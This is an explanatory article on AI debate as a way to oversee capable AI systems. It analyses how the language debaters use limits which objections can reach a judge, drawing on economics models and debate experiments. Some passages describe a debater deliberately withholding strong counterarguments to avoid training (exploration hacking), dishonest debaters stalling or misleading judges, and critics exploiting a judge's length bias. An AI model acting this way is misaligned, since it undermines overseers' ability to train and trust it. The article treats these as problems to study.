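# Expressiveness of the Languages Used in AI Debate

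## AI debate and the language between debaters and judge

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work a human cannot check alone. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a human or a weaker AI model reads the exchange and picks a winner. The result is used to train both systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea. Researchers now treat debate as one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

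### Why a judge needs help

Much AI training relies on people to rate or compare what a system does, then makes the behaviour they approve of more likely. This works as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad, but Irving and colleagues point out in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that this gradually becomes impossible as tasks get harder. People can demonstrate some tasks directly, such as picking up a block with a robot arm. They can't demonstrate a backflip in the body of an oddly built robot, but they can watch one and say whether it went well. They can neither do nor judge other tasks, because the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the flaw in an answer is too subtle to notice. One example, from OpenAI's blog post accompanying the paper, is an agent that coordinates a large set of industrial robots.

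A second AI system can help by pointing out flaws in the first one's answer, but the person may be no better at judging an alleged flaw than at judging the answer. The criticism may also contain a mistake, which someone would have to point out, and so on. Debate uses this regress by having the two systems keep answering each other until they disagree only about something the person can check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses a software example to illustrate how the dispute shrinks. One debater, the programmer, writes a large change to a program, and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The programmer traces through the function to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, saying that a library function called there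 does not behave as the programmer claims. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the version in use differs from the documented one. The judge then only has to look up a version number and does not have to understand the rest of the code.

### How a debate runs

The two AI systems are the *debaters*, though in some experiments people stand in for them. In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making statements until they reach a limit. The *judge*, a person or weaker model, reads the *transcript*, the record of everything the debaters sent, and names a winner. The judge can simply be told to reward whoever said the most useful true thing.

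The game is zero-sum: one debater gains exactly what the other loses, so neither has a reason to let an opponent's mistake pass. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sample a judge model's verdict eight times and reward each debater with its share of the votes, so a debater that wins six votes receives 0.75 and the other receives 0.25. Strictly speaking, this makes the game constant-sum, but the incentives are the same. Their debates also use a slightly different format, in which one debater offers a solution to a mathematics problem and the other criticises it without defending a rival answer.

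In the 2018 design, the debaters choose their own answers and may both choose the same one, so neither has to lie. But experimenters often assign one debater the false answer to test whether an honest debater beats one who is trying to mislead. The debate is mainly a training method, so after training, a user can ask a question and take the answer without a debate.

OpenAI explained the game with the question of where best to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska. The judge would find this answer hard to assess on its own, since there may be a better place that the judge has not thought of. Bob says Bali, which sounds convincing because Bali is warmer. Alice replies that the judge cannot go to Bali because the passport will not arrive in time. Bob counters that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater no longer expects another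 statement to change the judge's mind.

In this example, the judge's opinion may switch between Alaska and Bali at every turn, so the debate should not stop as soon as the judge feels sure. The debaters also leave out most of what they could say about the two destinations, such as Bali's beaches or the Alaskan summer. Irving and colleagues describe all the possible points and counterpoints as a tree, far too large to show to anyone, and a single debate as one path through it. If both debaters are strong, each steers towards the points most likely to win, so the outcome on that path is evidence about the whole tree. A debater who abandons a line of argument loses. If Alice had answered the Bali proposal by switching to Hawaii, she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best choice.

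### What the central claim takes for granted

The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater who lies against a competent opponent should expect to lose, and training should push both debaters towards honesty. Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing strategy alone. They regard the claim as empirical, and think it might be true for some kinds of question and false for others.

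For a refutation to win a debate, some true statement must defeat the lie, and the honest debater must be able to find it. This search can fail even when both debaters know that a flaw exists, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress in their work on obfuscated arguments, which are flawed arguments in which neither side can feasibly locate the flaw. The debater must then state the refutation in a kind and length of message that the rules allow, and the judge must see its force.

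The 2018 paper does not single out that last condition. Its formal description of the game includes a set of possible statements, which for question-answering can be any sentences of moderate length. When debaters use ordinary English, it is natural to assume that a debater who has found a refutation can also state it.

The holiday example shows what happens when that assumption fails. In a version of the story where expedited passports do not exist, Alaska is the right answer. If the rules let debaters report only the average temperature of a place in a given month, Bob can truthfully report that Bali is warmer. Alice knows about the passport but cannot mention it, so the judge, who likes warm weather, picks Bali. The wrong answer wins even though Alice was honest and had a decisive objection, and the judge reasoned sensibly from the transcript. Worse, the judge cannot tell from the transcript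 that an objection is missing.

Irving and colleagues note that sophisticated arguments will depend on concepts the judge cannot understand, and that people routinely reason with complex concepts nobody knows how to formalise. In such cases a debater may be able to send messages but have no way to get an objection across. Irving and colleagues also point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. A debate therefore needs some access to facts that the debaters cannot fake, as well as a language for arguing about them.

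### The language as a design choice

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, made the medium an explicit part of the theory. They separate what the designer of a debate generally has to accept, such as the state of the world and the true answer to the question, from what the designer can set. The second group contains these elements:

- the question and the answers that count as legal;
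- the *communication language*, the set of messages that debaters can send;
- the argumentation protocol, which takes the question, the two answers and the messages so far and returns the messages allowed next;
- the termination condition, which fixes when the debate ends;
- the rule for choosing an experiment, a check on the world that the judge makes after the debate, such as looking up a single fact;
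- the incentives, which turn the finished debate and the result of the check into rewards.

In their notation, the communication language $\mathcal{L}_c$ can be any set. It could contain all English sentences, or only strings of zeros and ones, a restriction they say a designer could make physically impossible to break. The protocol restricts the next message to the set $P(q, a_1, a_2, x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$, a subset of $\mathcal{L}_c$, where $x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}$ are the messages so far. A designer might choose English and still use the protocol to forbid questions or repetition. A program can enforce a ban on repeating the same string, but a ban on making an old point in new words needs a judge who understands the words.

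Henry Prakken, who studies computational models of argument, similarly describes formal dialogue systems as having a communication language wrapped around a topic language. The topic language expresses content, such as the claim that the passport will arrive late, and the communication language expresses what a speaker does with that content, such as asserting or challenging it. Kovařík and Carey's $\mathcal{L}_c$ covers both layers, so a poor choice of $\mathcal{L}_c$ can limit the content debaters can express or what they can do with it.

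The definition leaves out what messages mean to the judge. In a footnote, Kovařík and Carey suggest treating the judge as a parameter that may affect the legal answers, the protocol, the stopping rule, the choice of experiment and the rewards, but not the language. That is reasonable if a language is just a set of strings, but less helpful for working out whether a debater can get an objection across. A debater can encode any English sentence in binary without losing information, for example, but only a judge with a decoder will understand it.

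Four languages from the literature show how far apart the choices can lie.

In the 2018 paper's experiment, the debaters see an image of a handwritten digit, and each message reveals one of its pixels to a judge who cannot see the rest. A debater cannot lie about a pixel but can choose a misleading one. The language has no way to explain why a pixel matters or to dispute the opponent's reading of it. OpenAI presented the pixels as stand-ins for points in a natural-language discussion, because the language models of 2018 were not capable of such a discussion.

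**Short English statements.** English can express the passport objection and nearly anything else a person might raise. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay on experiments with human debaters and judges, sets no limit on the kind of argument, so a debater may give reasons, rebut the other side's reasons or warn the judge about a bias. Debaters can also use English to make broad claims that they must then stand by. If one debater says that a brown patch in a photograph is a dog's ear and the other says it is a collar on a white cat, later details may contradict either claim. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are critical to the success of debate, and conclude that it needs a language "rich enough to enable more abstract arguments".

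English statements can be false or misleading, and they take up the judge's time, so designers cap their length. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) told debaters to stay within 100 words a turn so that human judges would keep paying attention. Human accuracy still rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, so debate can be useful even with a tight limit. Kenton and colleagues capped length for a different reason. In their early training runs without a cap, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge model favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also kept the critic from making some points with enough nuance and clarity, even where a fuller explanation might have helped the judge.

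Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute to a single inference, simple enough to check by its form. A judge who doesn't know what a "functor" is can still see whether a conclusion about functors follows from premises that both debaters accept. Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy, since a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. In a fully formal notation, a computer could check each step, which removes most of that worry. But the debaters must first translate the question into the notation, and if a premise is wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too. For example, logic can show that a traveller without a passport cannot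 fly to Bali, but the debaters need other evidence for how long the passport office will take.

Language models compute internally with vectors, or lists of numbers, and they can exchange these directly. *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does this. It argues that choosing one word at a time discards information about the alternatives the model was considering. It calls natural language "neither necessary nor optimal" for communication between models, partly because people do not necessarily need to understand the intermediate debate. That is a fair point for the paper's purpose, which was to help models reach better answers together. In debate used for oversight, the judge has to understand the exchange, so a richer message helps only if the extra content reaches the judge.

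*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 151 designs in which several AI systems discuss a task and found that 99.3% used natural language. Only the system of Pham and colleagues was built on vectors. The survey covered only natural-language tasks, which favours natural language, and only 38.4% of the designs gave a judge the final decision.

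## What it means for a debate language to be expressive enough

A debater can find a decisive objection and still fail to convey it to the judge. The language may have no way to express it, the wording may be too long for the judge to read, or the rules may forbid the kind of move needed to raise it. These problems need different remedies, but researchers on AI debate have no settled names for them, and a complaint that a language is "not expressive enough" could mean any of them.

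### Three ways a language can fall short

*Representational expressiveness* is whether debaters can state a given argument or objection in the language at all. *Succinctness* is whether they can state it within the length the judge can read. *Move expressiveness* is whether the rules allow the kind of move the argument or objection needs, such as a question, a challenge to an inference or a concession. Alice and Bob's dispute over Alaska and Bali can illustrate how each one can fail while the other two hold.

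The version in which debaters can report only temperatures is a representational failure. Even with unlimited time and the freedom to question and challenge Bob, Alice could not say that the passport will arrive too late, because no combination of temperatures means that.

In another version, Bob claims that Bali had fewer than ten rainy days last July. The debaters can report the weather on any day of the month and can make any kind of move, but the judge will read only five reports. Alice needs ten to refute Bob, so her refutation doesn't fit, even though she can state every part of it. A message for monthly totals would solve this without raising the limit, so succinctness depends on the vocabulary as well as the limit.

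Now suppose the debaters have all of English and plenty of room, but may make only factual statements about travel. Bob says that the passport office is open on Monday, so the passport will arrive by Friday. Alice agrees about Monday and doesn't know when the passport will arrive, but she sees that the conclusion doesn't follow. "That doesn't follow" is a short English sentence, but the rules forbid it because it comments on Bob's reasoning. In Kovařík and Carey's notation, her sentence belongs to $\mathcal{L}_c$ but not to the set of messages that the protocol allows next.

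Research on formal argumentation uses a fourth sense, realizability, which involves no judge. A collection of sets of arguments is realizable for a given kind of framework if some framework of that kind has exactly those sets as its acceptable sets.

A judge can also reach the wrong verdict when the language is adequate. A judge biased toward beaches may understand the passport objection and still choose Bali. Alice may not know about the delay, or she may know and gain nothing by mentioning it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) discusses a version of this last problem called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy that would earn high reward so that training will not reinforce it. For example, a debater might hold back good counterarguments that it does not want humans to know about.

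The language caused a debate to fail if the same debaters, with the same knowledge and motives, would have convinced the same judge in a different language. The transcript rarely shows whether this is the case, because a missing objection looks the same whether Alice could not state it, did not know it or chose not to raise it. The causes can also interact. For example, Kenton and colleagues introduced a length cap to counter their judge model's bias, but it left the critic short of room.

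### Proving the truth and refuting falsehoods

A judge who cannot take the debaters' word for anything needs messages that show something to be true. A fully expressive language would then have a conclusive message for every truth. This is a strong requirement, and oversight may need only *refutability*, which means that for every false claim, some available message shows it to be false.

Economists have studied this difference in models of persuasion with evidence. The speakers know the state of the world, which is all the facts that matter to the decision, and want to influence a decision-maker, here the judge, who does not. Some of their messages are hard evidence, which exists only in certain states. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, looked for rules that lead the judge to the whole truth even with very little information about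 the speakers' preferences or strategies. They found that speakers need to be able to prove surprisingly little if the judge knows that the speakers' interests conflict, because someone then always has a reason to correct a mistake.

In *Language and Economics*, Lipman (2002) gives an example in which a judge must set the damages a defendant owes a claimant at a whole number from 1 to 1,000. Both parties know the right figure. The claimant wants a high award and has no evidence. The defendant wants a low award and can rule out any single wrong figure, but cannot prove the right one. If the judge hears two messages from the defendant and none from the claimant, at least 998 figures can remain open.

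The judge does far better by letting the claimant name a figure and the defendant reply. If the defendant refutes the figure, the judge awards the minimum, and otherwise accepts the figure. The claimant does best by naming the right figure, which no evidence can refute, so the judge learns the truth from one unsupported claim and one chance to answer it. Lipman points out that this is better than hearing 500 pieces of evidence from the defendant alone.

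### The exact conditions, with three states of the world

It is not always possible to refute every false claim. A reviewer can show that a program has a bug by producing an input on which it fails, but usually cannot show that it has no other bugs. Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, illustrate the difficulty with piano playing. Someone who can play can prove it by playing, but someone who can't play has no way to prove that, because a pianist could make the same random noises.

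Lipman and Seppi's approach can handle such cases by adding a burden of proof. Write $M(s)$ for the set of evidence that exists in state $s$. A piece of evidence $m$ refutes the claim that the state is $s'$ if $m$ is not in $M(s')$. When $M(s)$ lies strictly inside $M(s')$, nothing available in $s$ can refute a false claim of $s'$, so anyone who claims $s'$ must show something that would not exist in $s$. The evidence that meets the burden for a state is therefore

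$$B(s) = \{\, m \in M(s) : m \notin M(s') \text{ whenever } M(s') \subset M(s) \,\},$$

where $\subset$ means strict inclusion. In the simplified version that Lipman presents, these conditions guarantee a correct verdict:

- There are finitely many states, and every debater knows the true one.
- All debaters have access to the same evidence.
- For any two conclusions the judge might reach, some debater strictly prefers the first and some debater strictly prefers the second.
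- Every debater gets at least one turn, in which to name a state and present one piece of evidence.
- For any two different states $s$ and $s'$, if $M(s) \not\subset M(s')$, then $B(s) \not\subseteq M(s')$.

Lipman and Seppi call the last condition refutability, in a more technical sense than the one above. It says that the truth has evidence which both meets its own burden of proof and refutes the rival claim, except where the burden on the rival claim already rules it out. (Lipman's essay prints the condition without the second "not", but its proof uses the version given here.)

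The judge follows a rule called "believe unless refuted", accepting the first claim that meets its burden of proof and keeping it until a debater refutes it. If the refuting debater's own claim also meets its burden of proof, it replaces the refuted one. The verdict is whatever claim stands at the end of the debate.

Suppose a program has zero, one or two bugs, and both debaters know how many. Alice, the critic, wants the judge to find as many bugs as possible, while Bob, the programmer, wants the judge to find as few as possible. They have up to three kinds of evidence: $m_1$ is an input on which the program works, $m_2$ is an input on which it fails, and $m_3$ is a pair of failures with visibly different causes.

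| True state | Evidence that exists | Evidence needed to claim it |
|---|---|---|
| No bugs | $m_1$ | $m_1$ |
| One bug | $m_1, m_2$ | $m_2$ |
| Two bugs | $m_1, m_2, m_3$ | $m_3$ |

Suppose the program has one bug and Bob speaks first. He says that it has none and shows a successful run, which meets the burden for that claim. Alice answers with a failing input. A bug-free program has no such input, so she has refuted Bob and can claim one bug. She would rather claim two, but $m_3$ does not exist. If Alice speaks first, she can again establish only one bug and Bob cannot refute it, so the verdict is right in either order.

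If the program has no bugs, Alice cannot produce a failing input, so the claim "no bugs" stands. The judge identifies all three states correctly, even though no message in this language proves that a program has no bugs, or that it has exactly one.

Alice must bear the burden of proof. If the judge accepted "two bugs" on her word when the program had only one, Bob could not refute the claim, because anything he could show would also exist in a program with two.

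A small loss of expressiveness breaks the example as well. Suppose the language cannot express why a program failed, so debaters cannot show that two failures have different causes. Then $m_3$ disappears, and the evidence for one bug is the same as the evidence for two. Ben-Porath and Lipman prove that if two states give every debater the same evidence, and the debaters want the same things in both, no rules can reliably produce different verdicts in the two states. They call the resulting requirement measurability. At a minimum, a debate language must give some debater a message that is available in one state and not in the other whenever the right answer differs between them.

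A tight length limit can cause the same confusion for a different reason. If each message has room for only one failing input and Alice gets a single turn, she cannot show two bugs even though the language can describe both. A second turn would solve the problem here.

A new kind of move can sometimes make up for missing evidence. Ben-Porath and Lipman describe a procedure that would work for the piano example. One player says whether they can play. A second player, who knows the truth but can prove nothing, may challenge this claim. If challenged, the first player pays a large fine, and slightly more if they do not prove that they can play. The second player receives the fine if the claim was false and pays the same amount if it was true. The second player therefore challenges only lies, and the first player does best by telling the truth. The challenge conveys no facts about the piano.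 The players need not have the same evidence or opposed interests, but the fines must be larger than anything they could gain from the decision.

### When the judge can hear only some of the arguments

Tight limits can also make some mistakes unavoidable. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2000) calculated how many mistakes a judge must make in one such case. Five independent considerations each favour one of two debaters, and the judge wants to side with whoever has at least three. Both debaters know all five, but each can reveal only those in their own favour and cannot lie about them. Three arguments from one debater would be enough for the judge to decide correctly, but the judge has time to hear only two in total.

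The five considerations can fall in 32 ways. If only one debater speaks and wins by presenting any two favourable considerations, the judge errs in ten of them. Requiring both considerations to come from {1, 2, 3} or both from {4, 5} reduces the mistakes to four, the fewest possible with one speaker. If the debaters each present one consideration at the same time, the minimum is five, counting a 50% chance of a mistake as half a mistake. If one speaks and the other replies, the minimum is three.

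The best rules for replies treat a debater as claiming more than the literal content of their argument. Under one such rule, a debater who raises consideration 2 in effect claims that considerations 3 and 5 are also favourable. The opponent wins by showing that either of those is unfavourable, and loses by showing anything else. Whether a reply succeeds therefore depends on the argument it answers, even though all five considerations carry equal weight.

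People seem to listen in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students which city they would cite to counter evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok. The students had equally good evidence of improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. Half chose Manila, the closest to Bangkok, though distance has no bearing on the question.

The judge's three remaining mistakes disappear if the rules allow one more kind of move. The first debater lists three considerations without proof, and the second wins only by showing that one of them goes the other way. A first debater who has three can list them safely, but one who has fewer must include a false one. The judge sees at most one piece of evidence, which is fewer than before.

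Allowing concessions also works. A debater could then truthfully say that a consideration favours the opponent, and the judge would treat this as a code for a claim about three others. Lipman notes that the original rules cannot separate all the cases because there are ten possible trios of favourable considerations and only five arguments to stand for them. Concessions add five messages, so there is one for each trio. In this model, then, move expressiveness and succinctness are closely linked, since a new kind of move also lets a short message convey more information.

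The judge also needs a usable language. Glazer and Rubinstein suspect that real debates lack such finely tuned rules because people have to state the rules in ordinary words. With the five cities, a natural rule would be to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one outside the Far East. This is the best reply rule that uses only those two categories, but it produces seven mistakes instead of three.

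### Whether the results carry over to AI debate

In these models, evidence exists only when what it shows is true, whereas debaters can say any English sentence whatever the facts are. If they also want to win regardless of the facts, measurability fails, and words alone cannot make the verdict follow the truth. AI debate therefore depends on what the judge can check, such as a version number, a quotation or a step of logic. A valid argument counts as evidence in this sense, because nobody can validly derive a false conclusion from true premises, but the judge has to recognise that it is valid. Lipman observes that if forgery is possible, a house deed proves only that the person has owned a home or that someone has forged the deed. An obfuscated argument has a similar effect, since it looks like a proof and nobody can find the flaw. Ben-Porath and Lipman show that their results survive forgery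 if forging leaves the forger even slightly worse off. This is little help in AI debate, because a language model can write a false sentence about as easily as a true one.

The models also assume that every debater knows the state of the world. AI debaters may know much more than the judge but still lack the computing power to find a refutation. Lipman and Seppi's result does not cover a debater who is sure that a claim is false but cannot say where the error is.

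Mathis (2008) points out in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion* that Lipman and Seppi's rule relies on competition between speakers and cannot work with only one. Opposed interests look like the easiest condition to meet because the debate game is already zero-sum, but an opposed reward guarantees opposed behaviour only if training has taught both debaters to pursue it. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for "exploration guarantees", evidence that the models are not missing high reward by leaving strategies untried. They say that nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees of this kind.

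The last condition is easy to miss because it is built into the models. The judge in these models knows what evidence could exist in each state, and so rules out a claim on seeing it refuted. A real judge may read a correct refutation without seeing what it refutes. Mathis lists the listener's ability to verify a proof among the practical limits on what a speaker can prove. A message that the judge cannot follow is therefore not evidence for that judge, even if the language contains it and an expert would find it conclusive.

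Hagenbach and Koessler model such listeners in *Partial Language Competence*, though for messages that carry no proof. Each player understands only some messages and has correct but coarse expectations about how others use the rest. A judge like this who doesn't understand a decisive objection might give it only the weight that the messages they don't understand deserve on average.

In the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, this condition falls under the assumption of *good human input*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and learns honesty through debate. Good human input means that human judgements, or an AI model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach the judge. This requires limits on the humans'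 systematic error about reality and on the simulation's systematic error about the humans.

Buhl and colleagues set random mistakes aside because these should average out over the course of training. Mistakes caused by language probably would not. If judges cannot follow a certain kind of refutation, they will miss it in debate after debate, and training will reward the claims that only this kind of refutation could defeat. Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates to measure how well humans judge, comparing their judgments with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but they warn that the results may not hold where nobody can check the answer. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

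Even with good human input, a debate can go wrong if nobody can state a decisive objection. Buhl and colleagues measure debate against an ideal but impractical process in which simulated human judges rule on every path through the tree of possible arguments. That tree includes only arguments the debaters can express. If the language has no message for a decisive objection, the process leaves it out too, and a debate that perfectly reproduces the process's answers will repeat the mistake. Under a separate claim about the structure of debate, they raise the related worry that some truths may have no compelling deductive argument, because people or models know them only through rules of thumb learned from many examples.

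One of their suggestions for improving human input is to let debaters block kinds of claims that people systematically get wrong. Removing these messages from the language would make the judge more reliable, but it could also remove some honest refutations. A designer would therefore have to check that the debaters can still answer false claims with the messages that remain.

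## Debates in which only single facts can be stated

The simplest useful debate language lets debaters state only single facts. Irving and colleagues used such a language in their pixel experiment, and Kovařík and Carey later worked out mathematically which questions it can settle.

### Debating a digit one pixel at a time

Irving and colleagues used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black. The judge was a small neural network that saw four or six pixels in total. Before the debates, the researchers trained it to recognise digits from that many randomly chosen non-black pixels. Its accuracy was 48.2% with four pixels and 59.4% with six, and they did not train it further during the debates.

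One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing one non-black pixel. Both chose their pixels by search rather than with a trained model, trying 10,000 continuations per move and checking how the judge would respond to the finished set. In one debate over a 5, the liar revealed pixels along the bottom curve to make the digit look like a 6. The honest debater responded with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none.

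The researchers compared two rules for the liar. Under one, the liar had to name a false digit at the start and won if the judge rated it above the true one. To give the liar every chance, they tried all nine false digits for each picture and counted a win if any of them worked. Under the other rule, the liar named nothing and won if the judge's top choice was any wrong digit. The honest debater won this often:

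| Pixels revealed | Liar names a digit first | Honest debater starts | Liar starts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% | 59.7% |
| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% | 74.4% |
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% | 88.9% |

Every average is higher than the judge's accuracy on random pixels. Making the liar commit to one digit helped more than revealing two extra pixels. A liar who has named a digit can't switch to whatever the revealed pixels resemble, and the honest debater can look for pixels that distinguish the true digit from the one the liar named.

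Most of the lies that still worked were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because debaters could not reveal black pixels. If they could, an honest debater could prove that a digit is not an 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white. In the terms used here, this is a failure of representational expressiveness, because the debaters can show where ink is present but not where it is absent. Much of what they can show about a 5 would therefore also be true of an 8.

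The experiment compared debate only with random pixels. A later post, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, also compares debate with consultancy, in which a single agent names an answer and chooses all the evidence. The post divides each picture into 36 cells and shows the judge four. On MNIST, four facts are enough if they are chosen well. The judge gets 60.6% right from random cells, but 99.2% if a helpful program picks the cells that best support the answer of a classifier that sees the whole picture.

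An agent rewarded only for winning may choose cells badly. With a judge trained on random cells, consultancy became less accurate the more the agent searched, while debate held steady. But debate was at most 2.9% better than consultancy without search, which amounts to averaging the judge's opinion over many random sets of cells. When judges could learn from the cells that each method produced, those who saw only the cells reached 95.8% accuracy on MNIST with consultancy and at most 92.3% with debate. These judges learned from the correct labels, which nobody would have in real oversight, so the comparison is only weak evidence against debate. It does suggest that much of the 2018 improvement came from protecting a naive judge against selected evidence.

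### Kovařík and Carey's model

Kovařík and Carey call their mathematical version *feature debate*. A world is an endless list of features, $w = (w_1, w_2, \dots)$, each of them a number from 0 to 1. The question asks for the value of some function $f(w)$, which also lies between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, $f$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a debater can express doubt with a number in between. The debate then runs as follows:

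- Both debaters see the whole world and give answers $a_1$ and $a_2$.
- In each of $N$ rounds, each debater makes one statement of the form "feature $i$ has the value $x$". Nobody may repeat a feature.
- The judge starts with the correct probabilities for all possible worlds, updates them on the $2N$ facts by Bayes' rule, and arrives at $\hat{f}$, the expected value of $f$ given those facts.
- Debater 1 receives $|\hat{f} - a_2| - |\hat{f} - a_1|$, and debater 2 receives the negative of this.

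The judge adopts whichever answer is closer to $\hat{f}$, and the error is the distance between that answer and the truth. A debater does best by predicting the judge's final belief and giving that number as the answer, even if it is wrong. The debate is therefore only as accurate as the judge's final belief when both sides choose their facts as well as possible.

If the answer depends on at most $N$ features, the debate always produces the correct answer, because each debater has $N$ turns and can reveal every relevant feature alone. With $N+1$ relevant features, this is no longer guaranteed. For some questions the error can be 1, the largest possible, in the worst world, and for others it is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ on average over all worlds. The judge hears $2N$ facts, which would usually be enough if both debaters wanted to reveal the relevant features. But there are infinitely many features,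 so a debater who wants to keep the judge uninformed can spend every turn on irrelevant ones.

### Three documents and three switches

Suppose the judge needs a passport, a visa and a vaccination certificate to travel to Bali. Bob says all three are ready, and Alice says at least one is not. Bob is right, but the judge initially thinks each document has a one-in-ten chance of being ready, independently of the others, and so gives Bob's claim a probability of $0.1^3 = 0.001$.

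The debate has two rounds. In the first, Bob reports that the passport is ready, which raises the belief to 0.01, and Alice reports the temperature in Alaska. In the second, Bob reports that the visa is ready, which raises the belief to 0.1, and Alice reports the temperature in Bali. Bob's answer was 1 and Alice's was 0, so Bob receives $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$ and loses, although he was right. He needed three facts to prove his case, whereas Alice needed none, and one more turn would have taken the belief to 1. If both debaters had foreseen this, they would have answered 0.1, and the error would have been 0.9. Kovařík and Carey raise the error to 1 by making each required fact infinitely unlikely in advance.

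Their next example is parity, which asks whether the number of features with the value 1 is odd. A lamp controlled by three switches is an example if flipping any switch turns it on or off and it is lit when one switch or all three are up. Suppose all three are up, but the judge thinks each switch is equally likely to be up or down. The judge's belief that the lamp is lit stays at $\tfrac{1}{2}$ until the judge learns the third position, because that switch could still make the answer either yes or no. In a two-round debate, a debater can keep the belief there by reporting irrelevant facts, and the best answer for both sides is $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

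If the judge thinks instead that each switch has only a one-in-ten chance of being up, the belief swings back and forth. The table gives the judge's belief that the answer is yes in each example, when it really is yes:

| Relevant facts revealed | All documents ready | Lamp lit, switches up half the time | Lamp lit, switches usually down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.244 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
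| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, the judge is fairly confident at every stage and changes sides each time, so the outcome of a one-round debate depends on who speaks last. The judge's belief ends at 0.82 if the debater who says the lamp is lit speaks last, and at 0.244 otherwise.

Kovařík and Carey suggest using this effect as a warning sign. If swapping the order of the debaters changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth, and a designer can measure the change without knowing the right answer. The pixel experiment is consistent with this. When the liar did not have to name a digit, moving second gave the honest debater an advantage of 14 to 17 percentage points, and the averages were low. When the liar had to name one, the advantage was about 3 points. But a small difference does not show that a debate works, because the order makes no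 difference in the debates about the documents or the lamp with evenly balanced switches, and both fail.

How bad these failures are depends on what the result of the debate is compared with. Kovařík and Carey compare it with the truth. Rohin Shah, reviewing their paper in the Alignment Newsletter, prefers to compare it with the answer the judge would have given alone. In the documents example, the judge alone would answer 0.001 and be off by about 0.002 on average. Two rounds of debate reduce the average error to 0.0009, because Alice can expose a missing document in a single message. The debate fails only in the one case in a thousand where nothing is missing. For the lamp with evenly balanced switches, the judge does equally well with or without debate.

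This is a fair defence if the judge's probabilities are right. But if travellers usually have all their documents and the judge wrongly believes that they rarely do, the case supposed to occur once in a thousand times is the usual one. Kovařík and Carey make the same point about biased judges in general.

### Running out the clock

A dishonest debater can also use up the honest one's turns. Suppose Alice says, truthfully, that a program is safe to install. Bob reports that it uses a library with a security hole. The judge had not expected this and now thinks the program is almost certainly unsafe. Alice has to use her next turn to report that the installed version contains a fix, which only returns the judge to the belief held before Bob's report.

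In the model, Kovařík and Carey multiply $f$ by a function $S(x, y)$ that equals 0 if $x = 1$ and $y \neq 1$, and equals 1 otherwise. Here $x = 1$ means that the hole exists and $y = 1$ means that the fix exists. Both are so improbable in advance that $S$ has no effect on the judge's belief until Bob brings up the hole. If the question involves many such pairs, Bob can bring up a new hole on every turn and Alice never gets to present her own evidence. Alice is even worse off if a fix takes several facts to establish, because she then needs several turns to answer one message from Bob.

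Stalling is a failure of succinctness, because Alice could answer everything Bob raises if she had enough turns. Raising the turn limit helps only if Bob runs out of distractions before the judge loses patience. In English, Alice might say that the installed version fixes every hole on the library's published list and challenge Bob to name an exception, but feature debate has no message that can express this.

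### Questions that suit single facts

Single facts do better when each one counts separately, like the pros and cons of a used car. Let $X = 1$ mean that the car is reliable, and suppose that the facts are independent of each other once $X$ is known. Each fact then has a fixed weight,

$$\mathrm{ev}_j = \log \frac{P(w_j \mid X = 1)}{P(w_j \mid X = 0)},$$

and the judge's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the car is reliable, are the starting log-odds plus the weights of the facts revealed. Both debaters simply present their strongest facts. The order doesn't matter, and there is only one best answer.

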